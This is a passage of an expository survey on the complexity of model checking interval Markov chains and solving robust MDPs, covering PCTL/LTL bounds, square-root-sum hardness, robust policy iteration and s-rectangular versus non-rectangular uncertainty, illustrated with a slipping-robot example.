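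With a fixed nature, the separate evaluations no longer suffice, because all the requirements must refer to the same chain. Sen and colleagues use this to encode propositional formulas. For example, for a formula with variables a, b and c, the start state has a transition to one state for each variable, each with a probability in [0, 1/3], and the remaining probability goes to a sink. A variable counts as true if its transition has probability above 1/6, so every combination of truth values corresponds to some allowed chain. Each occurrence of a in the formula is then replaced by P>1/6[X a], and likewise for b and c. Some chain satisfies the new formula exactly when some truth values satisfy the original, which is NP-complete to decide. Every chain satisfies the new formula exactly when all truth values satisfy the original, which is coNP-complete to decide.

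The encoding fails if nature may change the probabilities, because P>1/6[X a] must then hold for every choice. Nature can always choose 0, so all three variables count as false.

Papers differ on which of the two questions they address. Sen and colleagues require all allowed chains to satisfy the formula, while Chen and colleagues ask whether at least one does. An algorithm for one question also answers the other when applied to the negated formula. A bound such as PSPACE therefore applies to both, but an NP bound for one becomes a coNP bound for the other, and vice versa. Sen and colleagues call their version both NP-hard and coNP-hard, but the NP-hardness relies on reversing the model checker's answer.

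The upper bound comes from treating the transition probabilities as unknowns, along with the reachability probabilities. The equation xₛ = Σ pₛₛ′ xₛ′ is then no longer linear, because it multiplies one unknown by another. Whether some chain satisfies the formula can be expressed as a polynomial-size sentence in the existential theory of the reals, which can be decided in PSPACE.

That bound improved in the autumn of 2026. Meiburg (2026) proved in *∃ℝ ⊆ CH*, a paper written almost entirely by ChatGPT, that the existential theory of the reals lies in the counting hierarchy. The counting hierarchy is a family of complexity classes inside PSPACE, built on the question of whether more than half of a randomised program's possible runs end in "yes". The new bound also applies to PCTL with a fixed nature. OpenAI released a similar proof about a week after Meiburg's manuscript was complete.

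### Adding up square roots

The square-root-sum problem is to decide, given whole numbers x₁, …, xₙ and y, whether √x₁ + … + √xₙ ≤ y. It arises whenever a program compares lengths in the plane, for example to decide whether a tour of several cities is shorter than a given limit. The two sides can be very close. For example, √9999 + √10001 is about 199.99999975, which is less than 200, but a calculator that shows six decimals displays 200.

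Exact ties are easy to detect, because the sum can equal a whole number only if every xᵢ is a perfect square (Elder 2026, *Square-root comparison, Turnpike, and exact semidefinite feasibility*). Near-ties are harder, because a program must know how many digits to compute before it can trust the comparison. The standard lower bound on the gap has 2ⁿ in the exponent, so the number of digits may grow exponentially with n. Eisenbrand, Haeberle and Singer (2024), in *An Improved Bound on Sums of Square Roots via the Subspace Theorem*, reduced the exponent to 2n, but their bound includes a constant that depends on the numbers under the roots. Nobody knows how to compute that constant, so a program can't use the bound to decide when to stop.

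The problem has been open since 1976. *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with L_p Uncertainty Sets* (2026) noted in May that no polynomial-time algorithm was known and that nobody had even shown the problem to be in NP. On 25 November 2026, Elder still described finding a polynomial-time algorithm as a longstanding open problem. OpenAI's new linear programming algorithm does not provide one, because writing x ≥ √a as a linear constraint would require including √a itself in the input.

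Chen and colleagues show that PCTL with a fixed nature is at least as hard. Their construction makes a chain compute square roots. Take x = 2 and y = 1, and let q = x + y = 3. The chain has three transitions with unknown probabilities a, b and c, and the formula contains requirements on passing two of them in succession, which force

ab = bc = ca = x/q² = 2/9.

The only solution is a = b = c = √2/3, about 0.471. The first transition leaves the start state, and the remaining probability, about 0.529, leads to a sink. The last requirement is that the transition to the sink has probability at least 1 − y/q = 2/3. No allowed chain can meet it because 0.529 is less than 2/3, which matches the fact that √2 is greater than 1. For a longer sum, each xᵢ has its own three transitions, and the transition to the sink has probability 1 − (√x₁ + … + √xₙ)/q.

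This adds to the NP-hardness result, because an NP-hard problem may still be in NP. A natural proof of a "yes" answer would be a chain that satisfies the formula, but the only such chain may have irrational probabilities like √2/3. A proof that the question is in NP would also put the square-root-sum problem in NP, which no one has managed to do in fifty years.

The square-root-sum problem lies in the counting hierarchy, as Chen and colleagues themselves reported, so its difficulty was never evidence against a bound at that level, and Meiburg has now proved one. Chen and colleagues therefore went too far in their broader conclusion that the PSPACE bound could not be substantially improved without a breakthrough on square roots. The hardness based on square roots is also conditional, because a fast way to compare sums of roots would remove it. The hardness shown by encoding logical puzzles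 would remain.

### Properties of whole runs

A single requirement is enough to distinguish the readings if it concerns the order of events in a run. Suppose the robot can back up, and consider the probability that it docks on exactly its third move. To do so, it must grip in the start cell, return safely from the middle and then slip. If p stays fixed, the probability is 0.95p(1 − p), which is at most 0.1995. If the floor is dry on the first crossing and soaked on the second, the probability is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.2565.

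Linear temporal logic (LTL) expresses such conditions on individual runs. More generally, an ω-regular property is any condition on infinite runs that a finite automaton can check, for instance that a robot visits its charging station infinitely often. PCTL cannot express this property, so Chatterjee and colleagues extended it to ω-PCTL. They showed that the PSPACE bound still holds when the unknown probabilities stay fixed, and proved a coNP bound for when they can change.

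The usual algorithm runs the chain and the automaton side by side. Each state of the combined model is a pair, such as "start cell, first crossing" or "start cell, second crossing". If the probabilities can change at each step, the combined model is another interval chain, which a polynomial-time algorithm can solve when the automaton is deterministic. If the probabilities are fixed, both pairs must use the same slip probability. Chatterjee and colleagues add this condition as an equation, which again reduces the problem to the existential theory of the reals.

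Benedikt, Lenhardt and Worrell (2013) showed in *LTL Model Checking of Interval Markov Chains* that the extra equations can encode almost any polynomial. Their chain repeatedly picks one of several coins at random and flips it, and each variable in the polynomial is the unknown bias of one coin. To represent the term x²(1 − y), the automaton accepts a run that begins with coin x landing heads twice and then coin y landing tails. To represent a sum, it accepts any run that begins with the flips for one of the terms. The acceptance probability is the polynomial's value times a known constant, so finding the best biases is as hard as maximising the polynomial. The problem is complete for the version of NP in which a proof may consist of real numbers.

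LTL formulas are shorter than the automata they describe, which raises the cost for both readings:

| Property | Fixed nature | Changing nature |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability | P-complete | P-complete |
| PCTL, some chain must satisfy it | NP-hard, square-root-sum-hard, in PSPACE | P-complete |
| Deterministic automaton | Complete for NP over the reals, in PSPACE | Polynomial time |
| LTL formula | PSPACE-hard, in EXPSPACE | In 2EXPTIME |

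For LTL, the fixed reading has the better upper bound. Its bound is EXPSPACE (exponential memory), and every problem in EXPSPACE is also in 2EXPTIME (doubly exponential time), the bound for probabilities that can change. With a fixed chain, the algorithm can use an unambiguous automaton, which accepts each run in at most one way and has at most exponential size. The usual method for changing probabilities needs a deterministic automaton, which can be doubly exponential in size. If the number of unknown probabilities is also fixed in advance, Benedikt and colleagues show that the problem is in PSPACE.

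For practical use, they propose a method borrowed from machine learning. It starts from some allowed chain and repeatedly raises the probabilities of transitions that occur often in accepted runs. The acceptance probability rises and converges, but not always to the highest possible value. If the accepted runs are the bad ones, the method can therefore find a violation but cannot prove that none exists. A changing nature gives a safe upper bound, since it can make every choice available to a fixed one. In the docking example, a verifier could report that the worst case for a fixed floor lies between the highest value the method found, which is at most 0.1995, and the changing-nature bound of 0.2565.

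### Intervals without endpoints

An engineer who has observed a transition knows that its probability is positive, but may not know a lower bound. Chatterjee and colleagues consider a variant in which nature must give a positive probability to every transition whose upper bound is positive. The interval for such a transition is open at the lower end, as in (0, 0.3]. Under this rule, all the allowed chains have the same graph, so for a fixed nature, checking any one of them is enough to tell whether an event has probability 0 or 1.

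When the intervals are open, the readings can disagree even about reachability. Sproston (2023), in *Qualitative reachability for open interval Markov chains*, gives an example with a single waiting state. At each step the process either moves to the target, with a probability anywhere in (0, 1), or stays put. If nature must choose one fixed probability λ, the probability of still waiting after k steps is (1 − λ)ᵏ, which tends to zero, so the process reaches the target with probability 1. If nature can change the probability at each step, it can choose 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8 and so on, and the process reaches the target with probability of only about 0.71. Starting further along this sequence makes that probability arbitrarily close to zero.

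The earlier proof does not apply because it needs a worst distribution in each state, and here nature can always choose a smaller number. Replacing (0, 1) by [0, 1] does not help, because it would allow λ = 0 and the worst case for a fixed nature would drop from 1 to 0. For open intervals, Sproston gives polynomial-time algorithms that decide whether reachability probabilities are 0 or 1 under both readings. The readings agree on all of these questions except whether the process reaches the target with probability 1 whatever nature does.

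### Which reading fits which unknown

Sen and colleagues describe an internet router with both kinds of uncertainty. It stores incoming packets in a buffer and sends them on. Its sending rate depends on which security features the owner has switched on, and the manufacturer gives only a range. These settings do not change during a run, so the fixed reading is appropriate. The arrival rate depends on internet traffic, which varies from moment to moment, so the changing reading fits better.

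If the process stays the same, transition probabilities estimated from samples should be modelled as fixed but unknown, because a confidence interval describes uncertainty about a single true probability. Collecting more data would narrow the interval. In the robot example, the probabilities should be treated as fixed when the uncertainty comes from worn tyres of unknown grip, but as changing when it comes from a leaking pipe.

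Even if the unknown probabilities stay fixed, an interval chain allows cases that cannot occur in the router. It lets the sending rate differ between fill levels of the buffer, whereas the router has one rate for all levels.

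## How hard is it to find a policy that holds up in the worst case?

When the policy is fixed and the transition probabilities lie in intervals, a polynomial-time algorithm can find the worst-case probabilities. Someone looking for a policy also has exponentially many candidates to consider. In an MDP with exact probabilities, a linear program avoids searching through them all. This program carries over to uncertain probabilities only if the actions and the probabilities are both chosen to maximize the result or both chosen to minimize it. If the agent chooses actions to counter the worst-case probabilities, the problem becomes a two-player game between the agent and nature, and a polynomial-time algorithm for it would settle a question about games that has been open for decades.

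The results below assume (s,a)-rectangular sets and a nature that sees the chosen action.

### When actions and probabilities push the same way

A safety inspector may not know which policy the robot will run. The inspector needs a bound that holds for every policy and every allowed floor, so both the actions and the slip probabilities should be the ones that make a fall most likely. In the interval model, with x and y for the probability of falling from the start and middle cells, this gives the linear program

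minimise x + y subject to  
x ≥ 0.7y and x ≥ 0.9y  
y ≥ 0.1 and y ≥ 0.3 (drive on)  
y ≥ 0.05 + 0.95x (back up)

Each inequality combines one action with one corner of its uncertainty set. An exact MDP in which a single agent picks both the action and the corner would give the same program. The solution is x ≈ 0.310, so no policy on any allowed floor fails more often than that. If there are too many corners to list, duality shortens the program as it did for a fixed policy.

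Puggelli, Li and colleagues (2013) built on this idea in *Polynomial-Time Verification of PCTL Properties of MDPs with Convex Uncertainties*. They lowered the known bound for checking PCTL formulas on interval MDPs from coNP to P. Their probability requirements must hold for all policies and all choices of nature, so an upper limit is checked against the largest probability over both, and a lower limit against the smallest. Suilen and Pérez describe the computed values as optimistic, meaning that the policy and the probabilities are optimised together in the same direction. The polynomial bound does not cover the problem of deciding whether some policy can withstand every choice of nature.

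For the robot, the four possible combinations give four different numbers:

| Actions chosen to make a fall | Slip probabilities chosen to make a fall | Probability of falling | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| likely | likely | 0.310 | No policy does worse on any allowed floor |
| unlikely | likely | 0.270 | The best guarantee a policy can give |
| likely | unlikely | 0.104 | On some allowed floor, no policy does worse |
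| unlikely | unlikely | 0.070 | The best policy on the most favourable floor |

A designer wants the policy with the lowest worst-case probability of failure. That policy is "drive on", at 0.270, so no policy meets a limit of 0.25. Randomising doesn't help either. The randomised policy that stayed below 0.17 in the parametric model can fail with probability 0.280 here, because the slip probabilities in the two cells can now differ.

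The linear program does not work when the agent minimises its failure probability and nature maximises it. Because the agent minimises, y must be at most the value of *every* action. Because nature maximises, an action's value is the largest over its corners, so y need only be at most the value of *some* corner. A linear program cannot express this "some" condition, because all of its inequalities must hold. Reversing the inequalities does not help, because y must then be at least the value of every corner of *some* action.

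### The translation into a game and back

In a turn-based stochastic game, two players with opposite aims move a token from state to state. Some states belong to the first player, some to the second, and in the rest the next state is random. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* describes how a robust MDP becomes such a game. The agent picks an action, which moves the token to a state that belongs to nature. Nature then picks a corner of that action's uncertainty set, which moves the token to a state where the next move is drawn at random using the corner's probabilities. For the robot in the middle cell, "drive on" leads to a state where nature chooses between slip probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3.

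The game needs a random state for every corner, so algorithms for games are directly useful only when the uncertainty sets have few corners.

In the opposite direction, every stochastic game can be translated into an interval MDP of about the same size. Each state where the opponent chooses a successor becomes a state with a single action, and each successor gets the probability interval [0, 1]. Nature may now mix the successors, but mixing never hurts the agent more than the worst successor alone. Random states keep their exact probabilities. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L_∞ Robust MDPs*, point out that the translation still works if every probability must lie within the same distance of an estimate. With two successors, for instance, a distance of 0.5 from an even split allows every distribution.

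### How hard the threshold problem is

For discounted reward, the threshold problem is to decide whether some policy has a robust value of at least κ. Suilen and Pérez studied it for uncertainty sets described by linear inequalities, the usual input format. An optimal policy needs neither memory nor randomness, so a list of one action per state is a short proof of a "yes" answer. Checking the proof means evaluating that policy, which takes polynomial time, so the problem is in NP.

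When the input lists the corners instead, the translation into a game has polynomial size, and Suilen and Pérez cite an earlier result that puts the problem in both NP and coNP. A proof of a "no" answer consists of one corner for each state and action. Fixing these corners leaves an exact MDP, and a linear program can verify that even its best policy stays below κ. The proof stays short even without the list, because each corner can be written with polynomially many digits, however many corners there are.

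A problem in both NP and coNP is very unlikely to be NP-complete, since the two classes would then be equal, which most researchers don't believe. But membership in both classes does not provide a fast algorithm, and finding one would be surprising because parity games reduce to the threshold problem, as Suilen and Pérez show.

In a parity game, two players move a token deterministically along the edges of a graph whose states are labelled with whole numbers. The first player wins if the largest number that occurs infinitely often is even. A known reduction turns such a game into a discounted-reward game, which becomes a robust MDP when transition probabilities can range over the interval [0, 1]. A polynomial-time algorithm for the threshold problem would therefore solve parity games in polynomial time.

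The main advance on parity games came in 2017, when Calude, Jain and colleagues found a quasipolynomial algorithm (*Favorite Theorems*, a 2024 post on the blog Computational Complexity). Its running time is n raised to a power of log n, which grows faster than any polynomial but far slower than an exponential. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released quasipolynomial algorithms for mean-payoff and stochastic games as well as parity games, in a collection of 722 manuscripts that Fortnow (2026) described in *Open No More* and catalogued in *OpenAI Math Collection*. These algorithms should carry over to robust MDPs whose uncertainty sets have few corners, because such MDPs translate into small games.

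Van der Heijden (2025) announced a polynomial-time algorithm for parity games in *Attractors Is All You Need*. Suilen and Pérez (2026) and later papers on robust MDPs still treated whether polynomial time is possible as an open question.

Suilen and Pérez also reduce computing bisimulation metrics, which measure how differently two states of an MDP behave, to solving a robust MDP. Each state of the robust MDP is a pair of original states, nature chooses how to match up the two states' random moves, and the optimal robust value of a pair equals the distance between its two states.

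### Robust policy iteration

Policy iteration is a classical method for exact MDPs that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. The robust version for discounted reward works as follows:

1. Start with any policy that picks one action in each state.
2. Compute the policy's robust value V in every state.
3. For every state s and action a, compute R(s, a) + γ min Σ μ(s′) V(s′), where the minimum is over the distributions μ allowed for that action. This is the worst-case value of taking a once and then following the current policy.
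4. In each state where some action beats the current value, switch to the best one. If there is no such state, stop. Otherwise return to step 2.

Suppose the robot earns 1 for docking, γ = 0.9, and the algorithm starts with the policy of backing up from the middle cell. The policy's robust value is about 0.325 in the start cell and 0.278 in the middle. Driving on from the middle has a higher worst-case value, 0.7, so the algorithm switches to that action. The new values are 0.667 in the start cell and 0.7 in the middle. Backing up once and then driving on now has a value of only 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.667 ≈ 0.570, which is less than 0.7, so the algorithm stops with the optimal policy.

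Suilen and Pérez use the dual linear program for step 2 and smaller linear programs for step 3. They also add a test that permanently discards actions. For each state s and action a, let Δ(s, a) be the value from step 3 minus V(s), and let D be the difference between the largest and smallest of the states' best Δ. An action cannot be optimal if its Δ is more than γD/(1 − γ) below the best Δ in that state.

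With the test, the algorithm needs at most T·|S|(|A| − 1) rounds, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and

T = ⌊|S|/(1 − γ) · log(|S|²/(1 − γ))⌋ + 1.

This is the same bound as for exact MDPs. If γ is fixed, it is polynomial, and so is the work in each round.

### Why the discount factor has to be fixed

*On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with L_p Uncertainty Sets* gives a smaller bound. Its proof defines the error of a policy as the largest gap, over all states, between the policy's robust value and the optimum. Each round of policy iteration multiplies the bound on this error by the discount factor γ.

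Now suppose the agent takes action a once in state s, instead of the optimal action, and plays optimally afterwards. Let f(s, a) be the resulting loss in the worst-case expected value of the next state. Two inequalities connect these losses to the error:

- A policy that uses a in s has an error of at least γf(s, a).
- If f is the largest loss among the actions a policy uses, the policy's error is at most γf/(1 − γ), because it loses at most γf in the first step, γ²f in the second and so on.

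Some action in the current policy has the largest loss, f. After L more rounds, the error is at most γᴸ · γf/(1 − γ), which is less than γf once γᴸ < 1 − γ. By the first inequality, no later policy can then use that action in that state. So every L rounds permanently rule out at least one state-action pair, and n states and m actions give only nm pairs.

L is 22 for γ = 0.9, 459 for 0.99 and 6,905 for 0.999. Each additional 9 makes the input one digit longer but multiplies L by more than ten, so the bound grows exponentially with the number of digits in γ. The method runs in polynomial time for fixed γ, but this does not give a polynomial-time algorithm for parity games, because the reduction from parity games uses discount factors that move closer to 1 as the game grows.

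The proof works for any closed and bounded uncertainty set, including sets with curved boundaries, because it does not rely on corners. However, it covers only the number of rounds. Each round requires a robust evaluation of the current policy, and the difficulty of that step depends on the shape of the set.

### Bounds that do not depend on the digits

A polynomial-time algorithm is strongly polynomial if the number of additions, multiplications and comparisons it performs depends only on the number of states, actions and constraints, and not on how many digits the probabilities have. Ye proved in 2011 that policy iteration is strongly polynomial for exact MDPs with a fixed discount factor, and Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick extended the result to stochastic games in 2013.

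The extension does not automatically cover robust MDPs. Asadi and colleagues examined L_∞ sets, in which each probability may differ from its estimate by at most δ. These are interval sets whose intervals all have the same width, apart from those cut off at 0 or 1. A 2021 paper had claimed a polynomial bound for them, citing the theorem on stochastic games. Asadi and colleagues call this an oversight, because translating a robust MDP into a game can give nature exponentially many choices.

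They prove a strongly polynomial bound by a different route. To evaluate a policy, they run policy iteration for nature as well. Each round computes the policy's values under nature's current distributions, then greedily chooses distributions that are worse for the policy. It is hard to show that this takes few rounds, because the sets of distributions have too many corners for a proof to discard them one by one.

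The paper on L_p sets has a simpler version of the argument, which also covers L₁ sets, where the total deviation from the estimate is limited. For each state, it ranks the successors from most to least harmful. It then compares how much probability nature currently gives to the first i of them with how much its best reply would give. The gap that matters most must shrink by half within a number of rounds that depends only on γ and n. Each gap is a sum of at most a few times n terms, and up to sign and a small factor every term comes from a fixed list of estimated probabilities and multiples of δ. Sums of this kind can have only about n log n different orders of magnitude, however many digits the terms have. Each gap can therefore halve only so many times. In total, nature's policy iteration needs on the order of

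n³ log n · log((1 − γ)/n) / log γ

rounds. This improves the earlier bound for L_∞ sets by a factor of n. Asadi and colleagues had first proved the fact about orders of magnitude as part of a more general theorem. Aletheia, a mathematics agent built at Google DeepMind, independently found a stronger version of that theorem shortly afterwards.

The same paper has a negative result for round sets. An L₂ set contains the distributions whose straight-line distance from the estimate is at most δ. Suppose a state has three successors with values 1, 0 and 0, each with an estimated probability of 1/3, and δ = 0.1. Nature lowers the expected value most by moving directly against the values, which gives

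1/3 − 0.1 × √(2/3) ≈ 0.252.

The result is irrational. One can build many such states, each with a different square root, and add an initial state that moves to each with equal probability. Comparing the initial state's value with a threshold then amounts to the square-root-sum problem. For every whole number p above 1, L_p sets similarly lead to sums of p-th roots. So even checking a fixed policy exactly is hard for round sets, although it takes polynomial time for intervals. The problem is still in the existential theory of the reals. This difficulty matters in practice only when the robust value is extremely close to the threshold, because value iteration can approximate the value to any accuracy.

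For other sets described by linear inequalities, Suilen and Pérez could not claim a strongly polynomial bound, because their method solves linear programs and nobody knew a strongly polynomial algorithm for those. OpenAI found one in late November 2026, as Huiberts recounts in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* Together with the bound on the number of rounds, the new algorithm makes robust policy iteration strongly polynomial for every set described by linear inequalities, including intervals of unequal width, as long as γ is fixed.

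### Requirements on infinite runs

A patrol robot that runs indefinitely may have to satisfy an ω-regular condition, such as returning to its charging station infinitely often. As before, the verifier combines the model with an automaton for the condition. It then labels each combined state with a number, called its colour. A run satisfies the condition if the highest colour that occurs infinitely often is even. For the patrol robot, the charging station could have colour 2 and all other states colour 1.

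In *Quantitative Analysis of ω-Regular Robust MDPs*, Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) compute the highest probability of a good run that a policy can guarantee. They first solve the problem for a fixed policy in polynomial time. Their algorithm looks for traps in which nature can make the run visit every state infinitely often. Nature wins in a trap if its highest colour is odd. If the highest colour is even, the algorithm removes the states with that colour and searches the rest for smaller traps. Nature's best reply is then to maximise the probability of reaching a trap where it wins, which is a reachability problem.

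Suilen and Pérez said that their results extend to reachability if nature cannot remove transitions, but left the general case open. Asadi and colleagues settle it for uncertainty sets defined by linear inequalities. They show that both the agent and nature have optimal policies without memory or randomness, and that the threshold problem is in NP and coNP and is at least as hard as solving stochastic parity games, which add random states to parity games. *Solving Robust POMDPs with Omega-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2026) reaches the NP and coNP bounds by showing that the robust models and games are equivalent. If the agent sees only part of the state, the ω-regular problem is undecidable.

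Policy iteration needs an additional step for these conditions. Suppose the patrol robot is in a group of states that all have value 0.5. Moving within the group does not raise the value after one step, so the usual comparison finds no improvement, even though a route that circles through the charging station forever may satisfy the condition with certainty. When no single action helps, the algorithm examines each group of states with equal value. It looks for a policy that guarantees a good run with probability 1 as long as nature keeps the run inside the group. Such a policy is better even if the run leaves, because nature can let it leave only by making a choice that is worse for nature. The algorithm may need up to |A|^|S| rounds, but it never builds the large game and its memory use stays polynomial.

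Interval MDPs are easier when every possible transition has a lower bound above zero. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* calls such models stable. In a stable model, nature can make a transition rare but cannot remove it, so whether a policy satisfies a condition with probability 1 does not depend on nature. A verifier can find the states where success is certain using the same method as for an ordinary MDP, and then only has to compute the robust probability of reaching them.

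Stability also affects which automata are safe to use. Some automata guess how a run will continue, and they can be smaller than deterministic ones. In an exact MDP, the policy can make the guesses because the probabilities of everything that may follow are known. The paper shows that the automata suited to exact MDPs also work for stable models. In unstable models, nature can wait for a guess and then remove the transition that the guess relied on. A verifier then needs a deterministic automaton or one whose guesses can be made from the past alone.

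### Which solver is faster

In practice, policy iteration takes far fewer rounds than its bounds allow. The L_p paper tested it with L₁ and L_∞ sets on gridworld, inventory, machine-replacement and random models with up to 256 states. The number of rounds stayed in the low double digits except on a long chain designed to be difficult, where it grew in proportion to the number of states.

Suilen and Pérez compared robust policy iteration with the bounded value iteration of Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft. They tested both on the robust MDPs from their own reduction for bisimulation metrics, with γ = 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.000001 for value iteration. The original models were maps of Frozen Lake, a standard grid on which a walker slips on ice and may fall into holes.

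| Map | States in the robust MDP | Bounded value iteration | Robust policy iteration | With the test for discarding actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 625 | 333 s | 15 s | 12 s |
| 10 × 10 | 10,000 | 5,298 s | 392 s | 314 s |
| 20 × 20 | 160,000 | More than two hours | Out of memory | Out of memory |

On the 10 × 10 map, policy iteration took seven or eight rounds and value iteration took 143 sweeps. For a model of that size with four actions, the general upper bound of Suilen and Pérez is tens of billions of rounds, and the one in the L_p paper is about 880,000.

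The comparison favours policy iteration more than it would on ordinary interval MDPs. In these models, nature's choice in each state is a linear program, and value iteration has to solve one for every state and action in every sweep. With intervals, the greedy procedure replaces these programs and takes much less computation. Policy iteration solves one large linear program per round, and on the 20 × 20 map the solver ran out of memory during the first one.

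For reachability and ω-regular conditions, Asadi and colleagues compared their policy iteration with the explicit translation into a game, with a limit of 120 seconds per run. In their inventory and random models, the number of successors per action grows with the square root of the number of states. The game became too large at a few hundred states, while their method solved inventory models with about 1,200. At the largest sizes both could handle, their method was roughly 10 to 100 times faster. On Frozen Lake, where a move has at most three outcomes, the translation was about ten times faster and could handle more than 10,000 states. Each uncertainty set in Frozen Lake has only a few corners, so listing them takes less time than solving linear programs.

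## What changes when one unknown governs several transitions?

The fast algorithms described so far allow each uncertain distribution to vary independently. If one unknown affects several transitions, the resulting bound may be too loose to use.

Suppose the floor is now so wet that the robot slips with a probability p between 0.4 and 0.6, the same in both cells, and that the limit on its failure probability is 0.3. The robot that drives on falls with probability p(1 − p), which lies between 0.24 and 0.25, so it meets the limit for every possible p. In an interval model, the failure probability ranges from 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 to 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so a verifier can no longer certify that the robot meets the limit.

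A slippery floor carries the robot past the danger in the start cell but creates the danger in the middle. When the same p governs both cells, these effects nearly cancel. If p lies between 0.5 − w and 0.5 + w, the true range of the failure probability has width w², while the interval model gives 2w. Measuring p ten times more precisely therefore narrows the true range by a factor of a hundred, but the interval model's range only by a factor of ten.

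A policy that passes in the interval model also passes in the parametric model, but a policy that fails may do so only because the interval model allows combinations of transition probabilities that no single value of p produces. Tools for parametric models reduce these false failures by splitting the range of p and checking each piece.

*Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem geometrically. Suppose the unknowns lie in a ball around their estimates, so they cannot all be far off at once. If each unknown belongs to a different state, the smallest rectangular set containing the ball is a box. With ten unknowns the ball fills about one four-hundredth of the box, and with twenty about one part in 40 million. Volume does not determine how much looser the bound gets, because the extra models may be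 harmless to the policy in question. But the bound is computed from the worst case in the box, which lies at a corner, where every unknown is as far off as possible.

### Links within one state

A delivery robot must choose between a left and a right corridor, and a cleaning trolley blocks one of them. The trolley is on the right with probability p, so going left succeeds with probability p and going right with probability 1 − p. Nothing is known about p. If the model treats the two success probabilities as independent, nature can set both to 0, and every policy guarantees 0. If both depend on the same p, the uncertainty set is s-rectangular, and a robot that tosses a fair coin succeeds with probability

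0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5

whatever p is. Neither corridor alone guarantees more than 0.

This guarantee relies on the usual assumption that nature cannot see the action, so the trolley must be in place before the coin lands. Randomising does not help if the range of p favours one side. For example, if p is between 0.6 and 0.8, always going left guarantees 0.6.

Kumar, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *An Efficient Solution to s-Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes*, worked out the best mixture of actions when nature has a budget in each state that caps its combined deviation from the estimated probabilities across all actions. A policy's worst-case value is the average estimated value of its actions minus a penalty. The penalty is σ times a norm of the policy's action probabilities, where σ grows with the budget and with the differences between the successors' values. The norm is 1 if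 the policy always takes the same action and smaller if it mixes actions, because nature must then split its budget among them.

Suppose three actions have estimated values 1, 0.9 and 0.5, σ is 0.3, and the budget limits the straight-line (L₂) distance. Always taking the first action guarantees 0.7. The best mixture guarantees 0.744 by taking the first action with probability 0.62 and the second with probability 0.38. Their estimated values exceed the guarantee by 0.256 and 0.156, and their probabilities are proportional to these amounts. The mixture never takes the third action because its estimated value is below the guarantee. Finding this mixture takes little extra time, so a sweep of value iteration takes about as long as in an exact MDP.

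The best probabilities can be irrational even if every number in the model is an integer or a simple fraction. Grand-Clément gives an example that amounts to the following. The robot may try again whenever it finds its corridor blocked, getting through on the left is worth 1 and on the right 2, and γ = 0.5. Let x be the probability of going left. For any fixed x, the worst p is either 0 or 1:

value at p = 0: 4(1 − x)/(2 − x)  
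value at p = 1: 2x/(1 + x)

The first expression falls as x grows and the second rises, so the best guarantee is where they are equal. That happens when x² + 2x − 2 = 0, which gives x = √3 − 1, about 0.732, and a value of about 0.845. The robot cannot improve this guarantee by remembering earlier attempts, because if p is also √3 − 1, both corridors are equally good at every attempt and no policy gets more than about 0.845.

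For (s,a)-rectangular sets, a list of one action per state is a short proof that some policy reaches the threshold, but a list of irrational probabilities cannot serve as such a proof. Suilen and Pérez show only that the s-rectangular threshold problem is in PSPACE, for convex sets described by linear inequalities. They express the problem as a sentence about real numbers, stating that there are action probabilities and state values such that, for every allowed choice of transition probabilities, each state's value is at most its reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state.

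Their own duality argument for fixed policies can be extended to show that the problem belongs to the existential theory of the reals and, by Meiburg's theorem, to the counting hierarchy. Once the action probabilities and the values are chosen, the inequality is linear in the transition probabilities, so dual variables can again replace the "for every" quantifier. This leaves a system of polynomial inequalities with only existential quantifiers. Checking a fixed randomised policy still takes polynomial time, because its action probabilities are then ordinary numbers in a linear program.

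### Links across states

If the same unknown appears in several states, value iteration no longer computes the worst case. On the very wet floor, it uses p = 0.6 for the middle cell, where that value is most dangerous, but p = 0.4 for the start cell, because the robot then reaches the middle cell more often. The result, 0.36, combines two values of p that cannot both be right. *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023) points out that value iteration solves the problem for the smallest s-rectangular set that contains the real uncertainty set, so its answer is only a bound. Checking only the two ends of the range also misses the true worst case, which is at p = 0.5.

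The best action in a state may even depend on places the robot will never see. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, a coin decides whether the robot starts in room A or room B, and the robot then makes a single move. In A its best action earns 1 − p on average. In B it can decline a bet and earn 0, or accept it and earn 2p − 1 on average, with p anywhere between 0 and 1. A robot that always started in B would decline, since p might be 0. With the coin toss, declining guarantees only 0 overall, since p might be 1. Accepting the bet half the time gives

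0.5(1 − p) + 0.25(2p − 1) = 0.25

for every p. The bet in B insures the robot against a high p in A, although no run visits both rooms. Methods that work out the best action in each state from that state's future alone cannot find this policy.

### Why even checking a fixed policy is hard

Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem proved in 2013 that computing the robust value of a fixed policy is NP-hard if linear inequalities may link the transition probabilities of different states. Grand-Clément presents a short proof, adapted from work by Goh and coauthors. It starts from the NP-complete Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is to decide whether, given n towns and a set of one-way roads, there is a round trip that visits every town exactly once.

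Each town becomes a state with a single action, so there is only one policy. Nature chooses the probabilities of the roads out of each town, which must add up to one. The probabilities of the roads *into* each town must also add up to one. The agent starts in its home town and earns 1 whenever it is there, so nature minimizes the agent's reward by making its visits home late and rare.

The additional rule makes the agent spend equal time, in the long run, in all the towns it can reach from home, so the average time between visits home is at most n steps. For a given average, the discounted reward is lowest when the return time never varies, because γᵗ is a convex function of t. The value is therefore at least 1/(1 − γⁿ), and it equals this number only if the agent returns after exactly n steps every time.

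With four towns and γ = 0.9, the lower limit is about 2.908. If the agent moves at random to any of the four towns, including the current one, it also returns home every four steps on average, but the value is 3.25.

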